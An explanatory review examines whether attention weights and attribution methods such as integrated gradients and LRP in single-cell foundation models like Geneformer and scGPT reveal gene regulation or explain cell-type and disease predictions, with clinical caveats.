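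Kendiukhov then used ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what changes. He set the output of chosen heads to zero, ran the cells through Geneformer again, and measured how well the resulting attention scores predicted the effects of silencing genes. With all heads active, the prediction score was 0.704. Removing the five, ten or 20 heads that best matched known regulation made almost no difference. Removing the best 50 lowered the score to 0.701, which was not significant (p = 0.10), but removing 20 heads at random lowered it to 0.697, which was.

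Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that look regulatory matter less than random ones, and that the useful information is spread redundantly across the network. The evidence for the comparison with random heads is weak. Removing 20 random heads had a significant effect but removing 50 did not, and in an earlier set of runs only one of three random selections made a significant difference. Even the significant drop was only 0.007, and the effect seems to depend on which heads were drawn.

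The order of the layers may also explain much of the result. The starting score of 0.704 is for attention in layer 13, which the model computes before it reaches later layers, so changes to those layers cannot affect it. The score stayed at exactly 0.704 after switching off every head in layer 14, and after switching off the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15, which also act after layer 13's attention. Switching off the feed-forward network in layer 8 lowered the score. These results are consistent with Kendiukhov measuring attention in layer 13 throughout. Many of the heads that best match TRRUST are probably in the late layers, where link recovery is strongest, whereas most randomly chosen heads come before layer 13 and can affect it.

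Another of Kendiukhov's checks, however, suggests that Geneformer does rely on the heads that best match TRRUST. To confirm that the interventions had disturbed the model, Kendiukhov replaced the attention weights in selected heads with equal weights and measured the change in Geneformer's own output. Doing this to the ten best-matching heads changed the output about 23 times as much as doing it to ten random heads. This does not show that the heads carry out regulatory reasoning, because heads near the end of a network have a more direct route to the output.

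The ablations measured how well one set of attention weights ranked genes after changes elsewhere in the network, so they provide little evidence about whether attention explains a prediction. To test whether attention explains a cell-type label, a researcher would have to switch off the attention heads and see whether the label changed.

### The same test in scGPT

The published study also runs the ablations on scGPT, which has 96 attention heads, using immune, kidney and brain cells. These tests measured how well regulatory links were recovered, not how well effects were predicted.

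In one version, Kendiukhov left selected heads out of the average without rerunning the model. Leaving out the 50 heads that best matched TRRUST lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.003, from about 0.71. The other 46 heads therefore contain similar information, but this test does not measure how scGPT would behave without the 50.

The other version switched off heads while scGPT was running, so the change could affect later layers:

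| Tissue | Starting AUROC | Change after removing the 20 best-matching heads | Average change after removing 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.799 | −0.039 | −0.063 |
| Kidney | 0.795 | −0.046 | −0.077 |
| Brain | 0.781 | −0.101 | −0.067 |

Here ablation did reduce the score, by as much as a tenth. Ablating the best-matching heads reduced it less than ablating random ones in two tissues and more in the third, but all three differences were smaller than the variation between random selections. This supports redundancy better than the Geneformer test does, because the ablations clearly had an effect and still no small group of heads stood out. However, with only 100 cells per tissue and such variable random results, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

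### What attention does encode

In K562 cells, attention in layer 15 of Geneformer recovered TRRUST links better than correlation did, with an AUROC of 0.750 compared with 0.649. Kendiukhov also compared attention with STRING, a database of interacting proteins, and found that attention identified those pairs best in the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.640.

Kendiukhov describes this as a hierarchy, with protein interactions in early layers and regulation in late ones. The trend is statistically significant but uneven. The score for protein interactions fell to 0.517 in the second layer and was back up to 0.574 in layer 13, while the score for regulation was already 0.691 in the second layer. These scores don't support a strict sequence in which the model processes protein interactions first and gene regulation afterward.

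An AUROC of 0.750 is also less useful when true links are rare. The K562 analysis had 175 TRRUST links among about two million gene pairs. On average, a quarter of the other pairs, or roughly 500,000, would rank above a true link. In every layer that Kendiukhov examined, none of the 1,000 pairs with the highest attention was in TRRUST. Some of those pairs may be real links that nobody has recorded, but a biologist could not tell which.

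Some of the recovery also comes from recognising well-connected genes rather than particular links. A few transcription factors have many targets in TRRUST, so a method can score well by giving those factors high attention with every gene. Kendiukhov shuffled the links while keeping each gene's number of links the same. In layer 13, attention scored 0.66 on the real links and 0.63 on the shuffled ones. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the score did not depend on matching the right factor with the right target.

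Results for individual transcription factors are a little more encouraging. Nine factors had at least four known targets that Kendiukhov could test in K562 cells, and late-layer attention ranked the targets of all nine better than chance. The average AUROC was 0.654 in layer 13. In RPE1 cells, the average was only 0.559 across 54 factors in a similar test, and results varied widely between factors.

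### How much survives correction for expression

Kendiukhov reports that 97% of this regulatory signal remains after one correction for gene expression and about 24% after another, which removes different things.

In layer 15, the correlation between attention and whether a gene pair is listed in TRRUST was 0.363. After correcting for co-expression, the tendency of two genes' expression to rise and fall together, it was 0.353, or 97% of the original value. Attention therefore reflects more than co-expression.

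The 24% comes from correcting for each gene's own properties, including its average expression, its variance and how often its count is zero. In layer 13, this reduced the AUROC for TRRUST links from 0.66 to 0.54, so the margin above guessing fell from 0.16 to 0.04, about a quarter of its original size. Correlation scores lost only about 9% under the same correction.

Both can be true if, for example, a model gives high attention to any pair of strongly expressed genes. TRRUST mostly lists well-studied genes, which may also tend to be strongly expressed. The model would then recover TRRUST links even if the expression of the linked genes never rose and fell together. Correcting for co-expression would leave its score almost unchanged, while correcting for each gene's expression level would remove most of it.

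The 24% is the more important figure for the claim that attention has learned which genes regulate which others, because a regulatory link depends on the pair rather than on each gene separately. The figure is approximate, since the two analyses used different layers and measures, and a more flexible version of the correction left about a third of the signal instead of a quarter.

The 97% figure also contradicts the title of Kendiukhov's preprint, which says that attention captures co-expression. The published title limits the negative finding to predicting the effects of perturbations. In the text, the preprint suggested that pretraining had not put any recoverable regulatory structure into Geneformer's attention, but the journal version says only that such structure gives no advantage in predicting those effects.

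### Grouping cells by state

A regulatory link may operate in only some kinds of cell, and averaging over all of them would then dilute it. Kendiukhov describes the dilution with a simple approximation:

ρ_pool ≈ (n₁/N) ρ₁

Here ρ₁ is the strength of the link in the n₁ cells where it operates, and N is the total number of cells. A link with a strength of 0.6 in 200 of 1,000 cells has a strength of about 0.12 in the whole sample, so it is easily lost among millions of other pairs.

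Kendiukhov's remedy, Cell-State Stratified Interpretability, groups cells with similar embeddings, calculates the score for every gene pair within each group, and usually keeps the highest score for each pair. Kendiukhov recommends five to seven groups for moderately mixed samples and reports that the method improves the recovery of known links by up to 1.85 times. Kendiukhov also sorted the cells into random groups as a check and found no improvement.

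This figure probably does not apply to attention in real cells. The published paper attributes it to brain tissue, but Kendiukhov's supplement reports the same 1.85 for 600 simulated cells in six states. In that simulation, the F1 score rose from 0.486 to 0.900 when the method received the correct groups. For Geneformer's attention in 497 real human brain cells, the largest gain in AUROC was 0.060, in a layer that had started near chance. Layer 13, the best layer, did not improve. Even these gains may be slightly inflated, because Kendiukhov lists the best of several variants for each layer.

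The published methods section also describes the scores within each group as Spearman correlations, not attention weights. If Kendiukhov produced the main result this way, grouping cells improves correlation networks, and the improvement is not evidence about what attention contains.

The problem that grouping is supposed to solve also depends on which measure is used. In kidney cells, increasing the sample from 200 to 1,000 cells made scGPT's list of top links worse in all nine runs, but the AUROC for the full ranking improved with more cells, from 0.86 to 0.93 at 3,000. Only 51 of the 3.7 million pairs were known links, so the top list was almost entirely wrong at every sample size.

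### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated Kendiukhov's comparison with gene variance or the head ablations. The closest independent evidence comes from *scPRINT*, in which Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) at the Institut Pasteur introduced a foundation model designed to infer gene networks. They pretrained it on more than 50 million cells and built its networks from attention, so their paper is also the strongest defence of the approach.

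They compared scPRINT, scGPT and Geneformer with GENIE3, an older method that predicts each gene's expression from the other genes and treats the best predictors as likely regulators. Across 26 cell types, they checked the networks against OmniPath, a database of about 90,000 connections drawn mainly from the literature. scGPT recovered 42% more of these connections than GENIE3, and scPRINT recovered 67% more. For about 20% of the transcription factors with suitable laboratory data, scPRINT's networks connected the factor to significantly more of its known targets than expected. scGPT's networks did not show this for any cell type. These results support Kendiukhov's finding that attention has some value for recovering connections, and suggest that its value varies a good deal between models.

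Predicting effects was harder. On a network derived from silencing genes in K562 cells, GENIE3 did best, followed by scPRINT's averaged attention, while Geneformer did poorly. Kalfon and colleagues suggest that GENIE3 benefited because the effects of silencing genes partly follow correlations in expression. This broadly agrees with Kendiukhov's result, although Kalfon and colleagues did not include a baseline as simple as variance, which might have beaten GENIE3 too.

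Choosing scPRINT heads instead of averaging them all could beat GENIE3. The heads that best matched the silencing data were selected using half of the known answers, and their combination was tested on the rest. This result is a fair objection to any study that judges attention only by an average over heads. But heads chosen to match OmniPath did not help with the silencing data, and different heads matched each reference network best. A researcher would need experimental results for a similar problem to know which heads to trust, and those results may not exist for a rare disease with few experiments.

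*Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) also finds the performance of single-cell foundation models on this task "far from satisfactory". It attributes this to pretraining, because a model can learn to reconstruct expression profiles without separating regulation from other patterns. This fits the evidence from Kendiukhov and from Kalfon and colleagues.

Other researchers look for regulation outside the attention weights. *Prediction of gene regulatory connections with joint single-cell foundation models* (2025) introduced scRegNet, which combines gene embeddings from a foundation model with a second neural network that uses known regulatory links, then predicts missing links with a classifier. Success with this approach would show that the embeddings help predict regulatory links, but not that a regulatory network can be read directly from the model.

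Kendiukhov has also studied the models' internal gene vectors, using sparse autoencoders and the distances between vectors. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that in scGPT these distances added information about TRRUST links beyond basic expression statistics. In kidney cells, they raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.627. They also improved on a combination of correlation and a method like GENIE3, by 0.023 to 0.085 in four data sets. But the gain almost vanished when neither the transcription factor nor the target had appeared in the classifier's training data, so the vectors may be useful mainly for ranking possible links among genes the classifier has already seen.

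### From cell lines to patients

Kendiukhov worked alone, so the study lacks the checks that co-authors can provide, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. Because the code and data are public, another group could fairly easily check which layer the ablations measured and where the 1.85 came from.

The choice of cells also limits the evidence. K562 and RPE1 are laboratory lines of fairly uniform cells, whereas gene regulation may differ between the cell types in a patient's tumour. Kendiukhov also included T cells taken directly from people and neurons grown from stem cells, but only seven silenced genes were usable in each, too few to support a conclusion.

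The reference databases are incomplete and favour well-studied genes, so a method's score drops when it finds a real link that nobody has reported. In one test on brain cells, attention, correlation and two specialised network methods all scored between 0.52 and 0.53, so scores against the database may not have separated good methods from bad ones in that tissue. scGPT's scores against TRRUST range from 0.46 to 0.93 across Kendiukhov's analyses, depending on the tissue and setup. A single published AUROC for link recovery is therefore a poor guide to how a network would perform in a new tissue.

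Differences in how laboratories handle samples could also matter. Kendiukhov used correlation-based scores for gene pairs to identify which of two sequencing methods had produced the data, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Batch effects could therefore distort a network built from such scores. Attention comes from the same measurements, so it could have the same problem, but Kendiukhov did not test this.

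The larger gap is that neither link recovery nor effect prediction is a diagnostic task. Both compare attention with biology, while a doctor who asks why a model called a cell malignant wants to know what the model used. A classifier might recognise malignant cells from marker genes without representing regulation. Its attention could then be useless as a regulatory network but still give some indication of what the classifier relied on. A model could also contain an accurate regulatory network that played no part in the label.

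Kendiukhov also tested only the pretrained models, not versions fine-tuned for diagnosis. If a diagnostic laboratory printed a network beside each result, a doctor might reasonably take a thick line between two genes to mean that one drives the patient's disease. The K562 results do not support that reading. Before using such a network even to choose genes for an experiment, the laboratory should compare the genes it would choose with a list of the most variable genes.

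## Tracing predictions back to genes with attribution methods

Attribution methods, unlike attention rankings, explain one chosen output. They divide a single number, such as a cell's score for "T cell", among the cell's genes. A gene's share is positive if the gene raised the score and negative if it lowered the score.

Attribution is easy for logistic regression on gene values, since each gene's share of the score is its weight multiplied by its value. A neural network has no fixed weight for each gene. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if the gene's value rose very slightly. But gradients can miss an important gene. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero,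 although the input produced the whole score. In the same way, a marker gene would get no credit if its expression were so high that a slight increase would not change the score.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects gradients along a straight line from an artificial starting profile, the reference input, to the actual cell. If F is the model's score, x the cell's expression profile and x′ the reference input, the attribution for gene i is

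IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The fraction α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the cell. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the formula multiplies it by the difference between gene i's value in the cell and its value in the reference input.

Suppose a model's score is f = x₁ · x₂ and a cell has the values 2 and 3, so the score is 6. The gradient for each gene is the current value of the other gene. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), gene 1 averages 1 and gene 2 averages 1.5, so gene 1's attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and gene 2's is 3 × 1 = 3. If the line starts from (1, 1) instead, gene 1 changes by 1 and gene 2 averages 2, so gene 1's attribution is 1 × 2 = 2. Gene 2 changes by 2 and gene 1 averages 1.5, so gene 2's attribution is still 2 × 1.5 = 3.

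Both answers are correct. The attributions always add up to the difference between the scores for the cell and the reference input, which is 6 in the first case and 5 in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It is also a useful check on the software, which approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Yet for the same model and cell, the two genes are equally important in the first answer, while gene 2 is more important in the second.

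Changing the reference input cannot fix another problem with the example. If gene 2 were 0, gene 1 would contribute nothing to the score, so "3 and 3" divides an effect that the two genes produce only together. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain such interactions. They also discuss a model whose score is the smaller of two values. With an input of (1, 3) and a reference input of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first value, because only that value limits the score. Another method, based on Shapley values from economics, gives each value half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between these answers is somewhat subjective.

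The mathematical argument for integrated gradients is that, among methods that follow a path from the reference input to the actual one, it is the only one that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and identical values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every proof of this kind fixes the class of methods in advance. The proofs also leave the user to choose the reference input.

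### What to compare a cell with

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the reference input because it contains no objects and the model's score for it is close to zero. They used this reference with a model that grades diabetic eye disease from images of the retina, and the attributions fell on a few spots that looked like lesions. The rims of the lesions counted towards the grade and the interiors counted against it. This is encouraging for medical imaging, but gene expression has no obvious equivalent of a black image, because a profile with no RNA would not describe a real cell.

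For a doctor, a healthy cell of the same type would often be a better baseline than an empty profile. Suppose an additive model gives a gene a weight of 0.4, and the gene's value is 6 in the patient's cell and 5 in the average healthy cell. The gene's attribution is 2.4 relative to an empty profile, which might put it at the top of the list, but only 0.4 relative to the healthy average. The larger number partly reflects how much RNA this type of cell normally makes from the gene.

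Integrated gradients is harder to apply to single-cell transformers because it needs intermediate points between the reference input and the cell. A Geneformer token is either present or absent, so there is no input halfway between CD3D and no gene. Software therefore usually interpolates between the embeddings of the two inputs, but the intermediate points may not correspond to any possible cell.

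Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, tested what can go wrong when a model such as scGPT adds a vector for a gene's identity to a vector for its expression value. They trained control models in which they randomised the gene identities every time data passed through the model, so the identities could carry no information. Integrated gradients still assigned 75–95% of the attribution to identity.

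This happens because the two vectors share the same gradient, and the method multiplies it by each vector's distance from the reference. If the identity vector is nine units from the reference in the direction that affects the score and the value vector is one unit away, the identity vector gets 90% of the credit, whatever information it contains. The ranking of one gene against another may still be useful, but attributions need to be compared with those from a model that could not have learned the pattern in question.

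Zhang and colleagues got a clearer answer by giving every detected gene in a cell the same expression value and retraining only the final classifier. For naming cell types, scGPT and scFoundation kept 98–101% of their advantage over a version with scrambled gene identities. So when scGPT's label for a T cell depends on CD3D, it may depend mostly on whether the laboratory detected any CD3D. A doctor could be wrong to take a high attribution to mean that the gene was unusually active. But these percentages are averages over 24 donors, and scGPT's macro F1 for individual donors changed by between −16.8 and +8.4 points.

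### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards through the network and needs no line of intermediate inputs. According to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), researchers originally designed it in 2015 to find the pixels behind an image classifier's output. It starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. The basic rule is

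Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j in the forward pass. Each unit therefore divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose a T-cell score of 6 comes from two hidden units, which contribute 4 and 2. The first unit received 3 from gene A and 1 from gene B, so it passes down 3 and 1. The second received 5 from gene B and −1 from gene C, a total of 4. It passes down only 2, in the same proportions, so gene B gets 2.5 and gene C gets −0.5. The totals are 3 for gene A, 3.5 for gene B and −0.5 for gene C, which add up to 6.

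The rule produces very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 and −4.9, its total is 0.1, and the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 50 and −49. Programmers usually add a small number to the denominator to prevent this, although doing so loses a little relevance.

Attention also needs special treatment because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input genes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes two solutions. One treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. The other, AttnLRP, divides the relevance between the weights and the values. In image transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP preserved only 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% for the fixed-weight rule. When most of the relevance is lost, the attributions no longer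 add up to the model's score, so a laboratory that reports them as percentages of that score should check the total.

LRP can also assign different attributions to two networks that give identical outputs for every input, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed by constructing such a pair. Integrated gradients avoids this problem. With LRP, two versions of a diagnostic model could give the same result for every patient but receive different explanations.

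### Testing explanations of cell-type labels

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study so far of attribution in these models. The group, from the Technical University of Berlin and Microsoft Research, explained the outputs of classifiers built on Cell2Sentence and scGPT.

They used 61,350 blood cells from 106 donors, labeled by four broad types and 22 subtypes, and 61,250 nuclei from adult human brains, labeled by seven broad types. They froze each foundation model and trained a linear probe, a single layer of weights that turns the final embedding into a score for each cell type. LRP then passed the score for the chosen label back through the probe and the whole frozen model to the genes. Tracing the score this way goes further than showing that an embedding contains information about cell type,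 because a model can contain information that its output does not use.

To choose a method, they ranked each cell's genes by attribution and disrupted them one at a time, once starting with the most relevant gene and once with the least relevant. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the difference between the areas under the two score curves, so higher is better. The columns use different scales and are not comparable with each other.

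| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | scGPT, blood version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, AttnLRP rule | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| LRP, fixed-weight rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, did no better than a random order in the Gemma2-2B model and barely better in the Pythia model. In scGPT it beat a random order but did far worse than LRP. These results are direct single-cell evidence for the doubts language researchers had raised about attention.

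The poor results for integrated gradients are harder to interpret. In scGPT it did worse than random, meaning that the genes it ranked lowest affected the score more than those it ranked highest. A poor reference input could be responsible. The test also replaces the disrupted genes with other values, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice of replacement heavily affects how attribution methods rank in such tests. LRP is clearly the better choice for these models under this test, but another way of disrupting genes might narrow the gap.

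### Marker genes and wrong labels

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues next checked whether the genes with the highest relevance were known markers of the predicted cell type. They scored each ranking by average precision. If a cell has three markers, ranked 1st, 2nd and 10th, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/10) / 3, or about 0.77. If they are ranked 20th, 40th and 60th, it is 0.05.

LRP recovered markers much better than ranking genes by expression, for every model and task. Expression is a weak baseline, though, because the most active genes in a cell are often housekeeping genes. The marker lists also favor attribution. The group gathered candidate markers from outside databases but then assessed them partly by how strongly their expression differed between cell types in the same benchmark data. A classifier trained on those cell types would naturally use such genes. A differential expression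 test would have been a stronger baseline.

When a model assigned the wrong blood subtype, the relevant genes matched the markers less well than when it assigned the right one. The group could test this only on subtypes, because each model made at most five errors on the broader tasks. A laboratory might be able to use a weak match as a warning and send the cell to an expert.

This result is partly to be expected. If a model mislabels a CD8 T cell as a CD4 T cell, the cell probably expresses few CD4 markers, so a simple check of marker expression might give the same warning without LRP. A laboratory also cannot tell from a difference in averages how many errors a particular cut-off would catch, or how many correct results it would flag for review. All the blood and brain samples were normal, so the study did not test whether the pattern holds in diseased tissue.

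### A possible shortcut in Cell2Sentence

Cell2Sentence lists a cell's genes from most to least active, and a gene's position in the list is the only information about its expression. Language models also treat early and late words differently for reasons unrelated to biology. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues divided each list of 200 genes into ten groups of 20 and added up the relevance in each group. Most of the relevance fell on the earliest genes, especially in the Gemma2-2B version.

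This might mean that the model uses a shortcut and attends most to whatever comes first, or that highly expressed genes are informative. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish these explanations. Moving a gene to a later position would not distinguish them either, because the input would then describe a different cell.

The LRP rules are another obstacle. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual rules for transformers assign no relevance to position, even though models such as Pythia and Gemma build it into every attention calculation. The rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used include none for position, so any influence of position would be missing from the results or credited to genes. Bakish and colleagues developed rules that track position separately and found that these gave more faithful explanations of text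 and image models. Applying those rules to Cell2Sentence would be a sensible next step.

### Markers that depend on their context

Some marker genes belong to several related cell types and cannot distinguish them on their own. Effector memory CD4 and CD8 T cells, for example, share CCL5 and GZMA. For four such pairs of subtypes, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues explained the difference between the two subtypes' scores, so positive relevance favoured one subtype and negative relevance favoured the other.

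They used Symbolic XAI, an extension of LRP that assigns relevance to combinations of genes as well as to single genes. For each pair of subtypes, they added up the relevance of all combinations containing at least one shared marker, and separately the relevance of combinations containing only shared markers.

Suppose marker A has a relevance of 0.1 on its own, markers A and B together have 0, marker A combined with other genes has 1.2, and marker B combined with other genes has 0.5. The total including other genes is then 1.8, while the total for the markers alone is 0.1. In the real results, the total for shared markers alone was also close to zero, while the total including other genes varied widely between cells and often favoured one subtype. The markers therefore influenced the label mainly through their combinations with other genes.

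That agrees with biology, since genes shared by two cell types should not separate them. It would be useful to know whether random pairs of genes behave the same way, because two genes are a small part of an input that can contain 1,000. The finding is still a reason for caution about any explanation that lists genes with scores. A line such as "CCL5: +1.4" looks like a fixed fact about CCL5, but the same amount of CCL5 might have no effect, or support the opposite label, in a cell with different genes on the list, because one gene's effect can depend on the others, as in f = x₁ · x₂.

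### A simulated network with known answers

Because reference maps of gene regulation are incomplete, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes, each under the control of ten others, for which they knew every link. The simulation follows the equation

dx = (Ax + b + γ) dt + σ dw

Here x is the activity of the genes, A the regulatory links, b the baseline, γ the perturbation and σ dw random noise. The direct effect of a perturbation on other genes is Aγ. Once the cells have settled, their average activity stops changing, so Ax + b + γ = 0 when x is that average. The perturbation has then shifted the average by −A⁻¹γ, which is the total effect, including indirect changes.

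The group trained scGPT from scratch on eight million simulated cells and joined it to STATE, a model that predicts the effects of perturbations. They then trained the combined model on about a million perturbed cells and five million controls. The combined model told the perturbations apart and got the general pattern of the strongest responses right. But its error across all genes was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 from predicting the average perturbed cell every time.

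One LRP score measured how much the input that names the perturbation contributed to each gene's predicted value, and a second measured the contribution of the perturbed gene's own expression in an untreated cell. The first matched the true network about as well as the model's ordinary predictions did, so it added little. The second recovered direct links slightly better than chance but did not show whether the perturbed gene raised or lowered its target's expression. Comparing the simulated cells before and after each perturbation worked far better than either score, which shows that the data contained much more information about regulation than LRP could extract from the model.

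### A possible sign of unreliable predictions

The most practical finding is that predictions tended to be better when a larger share of the relevance fell on the perturbation input, with a rank correlation of 0.897 across perturbations. Simple features of the output could explain some of this, for instance if predictions of large changes tend to be better. The correlation was still 0.666 after adjustment for the size, spread and sparsity of the predicted changes.

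A reasonable explanation for this is that if a model predicts roughly the same response to every drug, the drug's name contributes little to its output, and the prediction is probably poor. Researchers could check the name's contribution before an experiment, without knowing the true response, and give predictions where it is low a lower priority.

The evidence is still too limited for a laboratory to rely on this. It comes from one model and one simulation, and the model had trained on all 128 perturbations, whereas the compounds that matter most in drug discovery are outside the training data. Removing the perturbation input altogether may also be an easier way to get the same information, since the resulting changes in output agreed closely with the LRP scores (a rank correlation of 0.814).

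### When known links are few

Real laboratories know only some regulatory links, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the test with most of the network hidden. For each perturbation, they took the six genes that responded most strongly and revealed only which of these were direct targets. They counted how many of the known targets appeared among the 20 genes with the highest scores. A random ranking of the 127 other genes would place about 16% of the known targets in the top 20.

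All the scores did clearly better than random targets, and better than when the group shuffled which perturbation belonged to which result. Many papers would report from these comparisons alone that the model had learned gene regulation. The group also compared the scores with rewired networks, in which every gene keeps its number of links but the links go to the wrong partners. For example, if A regulates B and C regulates D, rewiring could make A regulate D and C regulate B. No score matched the true network significantly better than it matched the rewired ones.

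This is probably because all the revealed targets were among the six strongest responders. A score that ranks strong responders highly will find them whether or not they are direct targets, so it will do equally well when rewiring has changed which of the six are targets.

Finding known targets under these conditions therefore does not show that the model has identified direct regulation, still less that an unlisted gene with a high score is a new target. The failure also does not prove that the model learned nothing. With the full network available, the scores based on the perturbed gene's expression beat the rewired networks on direct links (p = 0.001), but a laboratory with partial knowledge of the network could not have confirmed this small amount of real information.

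Well-connected genes can inflate results on real data too, as the tests of attention against TRRUST showed. Zhang and colleagues separated 715 TRRUST regulator–target pairs from other pairs of equally common genes almost perfectly, just by counting each gene's TRRUST links.

### SIGnature and Kawasaki disease

Genentech, an American biotechnology company, has used attribution to search for shared disease processes. Its tool, SIGnature, scores how important each gene is in each cell. In *Scoring gene importance by interpreting single-cell foundation models*, Gold, Reyes and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores contain less technical noise than raw expression, emphasise regulatory genes and make studies easier to compare. SIGnature works with models including SCimilarity and scFoundation, and comes with precomputed scores so that users can search a large collection quickly.

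SIGnature explains an embedding, whereas Rezaei Jafari and colleagues explained the score for a label. A high SIGnature score means a gene strongly influenced how the model represented the cell. None of the numbers in an embedding stands for a disease, so a SIGnature score is not evidence for or against a diagnosis.

Gold and colleagues demonstrated the tool on MS1, a poorly understood pattern of gene activity in monocytes, a type of white blood cell. Earlier researchers had found that MS1 distinguished patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from healthy people. MS1 also appears in severe COVID-19. A search of 400 studies linked it to several other conditions with extreme inflammation, including Kawasaki disease. In *Delineation of single-cell Altas provides new insights*, Lin, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe Kawasaki disease as an inflammation of the blood vessels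 that causes persistent high fever in children and is the leading cause of damage to their coronary arteries in developed countries.

The group then tested the link in the laboratory and found that serum (the liquid part of blood) from patients with Kawasaki disease induced the MS1 state. This is much stronger evidence than a list of plausible genes, because the experiment could have failed. It suggests that something in the patients' blood pushes monocytes into this state, which gives researchers a place to look for a treatment.

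The experiment does not show that attribution was necessary to find the link, which would require running the same search with raw expression values. An untrained network would be another useful comparison. When Zhang and colleagues deleted genes from the input, the shift in an untrained model's embedding depended almost entirely on the gene's expression level, how common the gene was and the number of genes in the cell. In trained models, these factors still explained a quarter to a half of the shift. SIGnature uses a different technique, but any embedding-based score could have a similar bias.

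MS1 alone is also unlikely to work as a diagnostic test for Kawasaki disease. Doctors need to distinguish the disease from infections in feverish children, and MS1 also occurs in sepsis and severe COVID-19. Its presence across these conditions made it useful for finding a shared mechanism but makes it less specific. *Monocyte Single‐Cell‐Type Gene Expression Analysis Differentiates Kawasaki Disease From Viral Infection* (Tang, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the diagnostic question directly, also using monocyte genes.

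### From a patient to cells to genes

A patient-level test needs to be explained in at least two steps, from the patient to the important cells and from those cells to genes. *scMILD* (Jeong, Choi and Kim, 2026) provides both. Its model uses multiple-instance learning to weight each cell, and an additional training step separates disease-related cells from the rest. The model is a small network, not a foundation model, but the same approach would work with embeddings from one.

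Jeong and colleagues tested the first step on artificial samples that mixed normal cells with cells in which researchers had activated a particular gene. When samples had 400 cells and 20% of the cells in the case samples were altered, scMILD's weights distinguished the altered cells with an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.615 for a standard multiple-instance model. They then trained scMILD on 254 blood samples from people with COVID-19, and it separated hospitalised from mild cases with an AUROC of 0.956. The cells with the highest weights were mostly monocytes.

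In the second step, they applied integrated gradients to these monocytes, with a reference input of zero for every gene, to explain the weight the model gave each cell. The resulting list therefore shows which genes contributed to a monocyte's weight, not which genes led the model to classify the patient as a hospitalised case.

Jeong and colleagues compared the important monocytes with the others and found that changes in gene importance closely followed changes in expression, with a correlation of 0.969. They take this to confirm that scMILD prioritises genes known to matter in severe COVID-19. But the reference input makes a close match almost inevitable. When it is zero, the first factor in the integrated gradients formula is just the gene's expression. In a purely additive model, a gene with twice the expression in one group of cells would have twice the attribution there, whatever its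 weight, so even random weights would give a near-perfect correlation.

The exceptions, genes whose importance differed much more than their expression, are more informative. Expression of TYROBP, a gene involved in activating immune cells, was only about 4% higher in the important monocytes, but its importance was about 80% higher. IRF7, which controls the response to viruses, showed a smaller gap in the same direction. As Jeong and colleagues suggest, these genes could be regulators whose influence exceeds their change in expression. A good first test would be to change their values in the input and check whether the patient's classification changes.

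The group also took the absolute value of every attribution, which removes the distinction between genes that raise a cell's weight and genes that lower it. They describe the gene CST3 as having "strong negative importance", but after this step a negative value can only mean that the gene had less influence in the important monocytes than in the others.

Their results show why direction matters. A model trained on COVID-19 recognised lupus, an autoimmune disease, with an AUROC of 0.90, while a model trained on lupus reached only 0.72 on COVID-19. Jeong and colleagues traced the difference to a group of genes that help present antigens to the immune system. These genes are more active in lupus and less active in severe COVID-19. A list of absolute importances could rank them near the top for both diseases without showing that their activity changes in opposite directions.

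### What a clinician could check

Suppose a hospital laboratory reports that a COVID-19 patient's blood resembles that of people who needed hospital care, and lists the most important cells and genes. A doctor or pathologist could check that the cells are monocytes, using markers that the model did not choose. They could also check that the listed genes were present in reasonable amounts, and repeat the test if several of those genes respond to sample handling.

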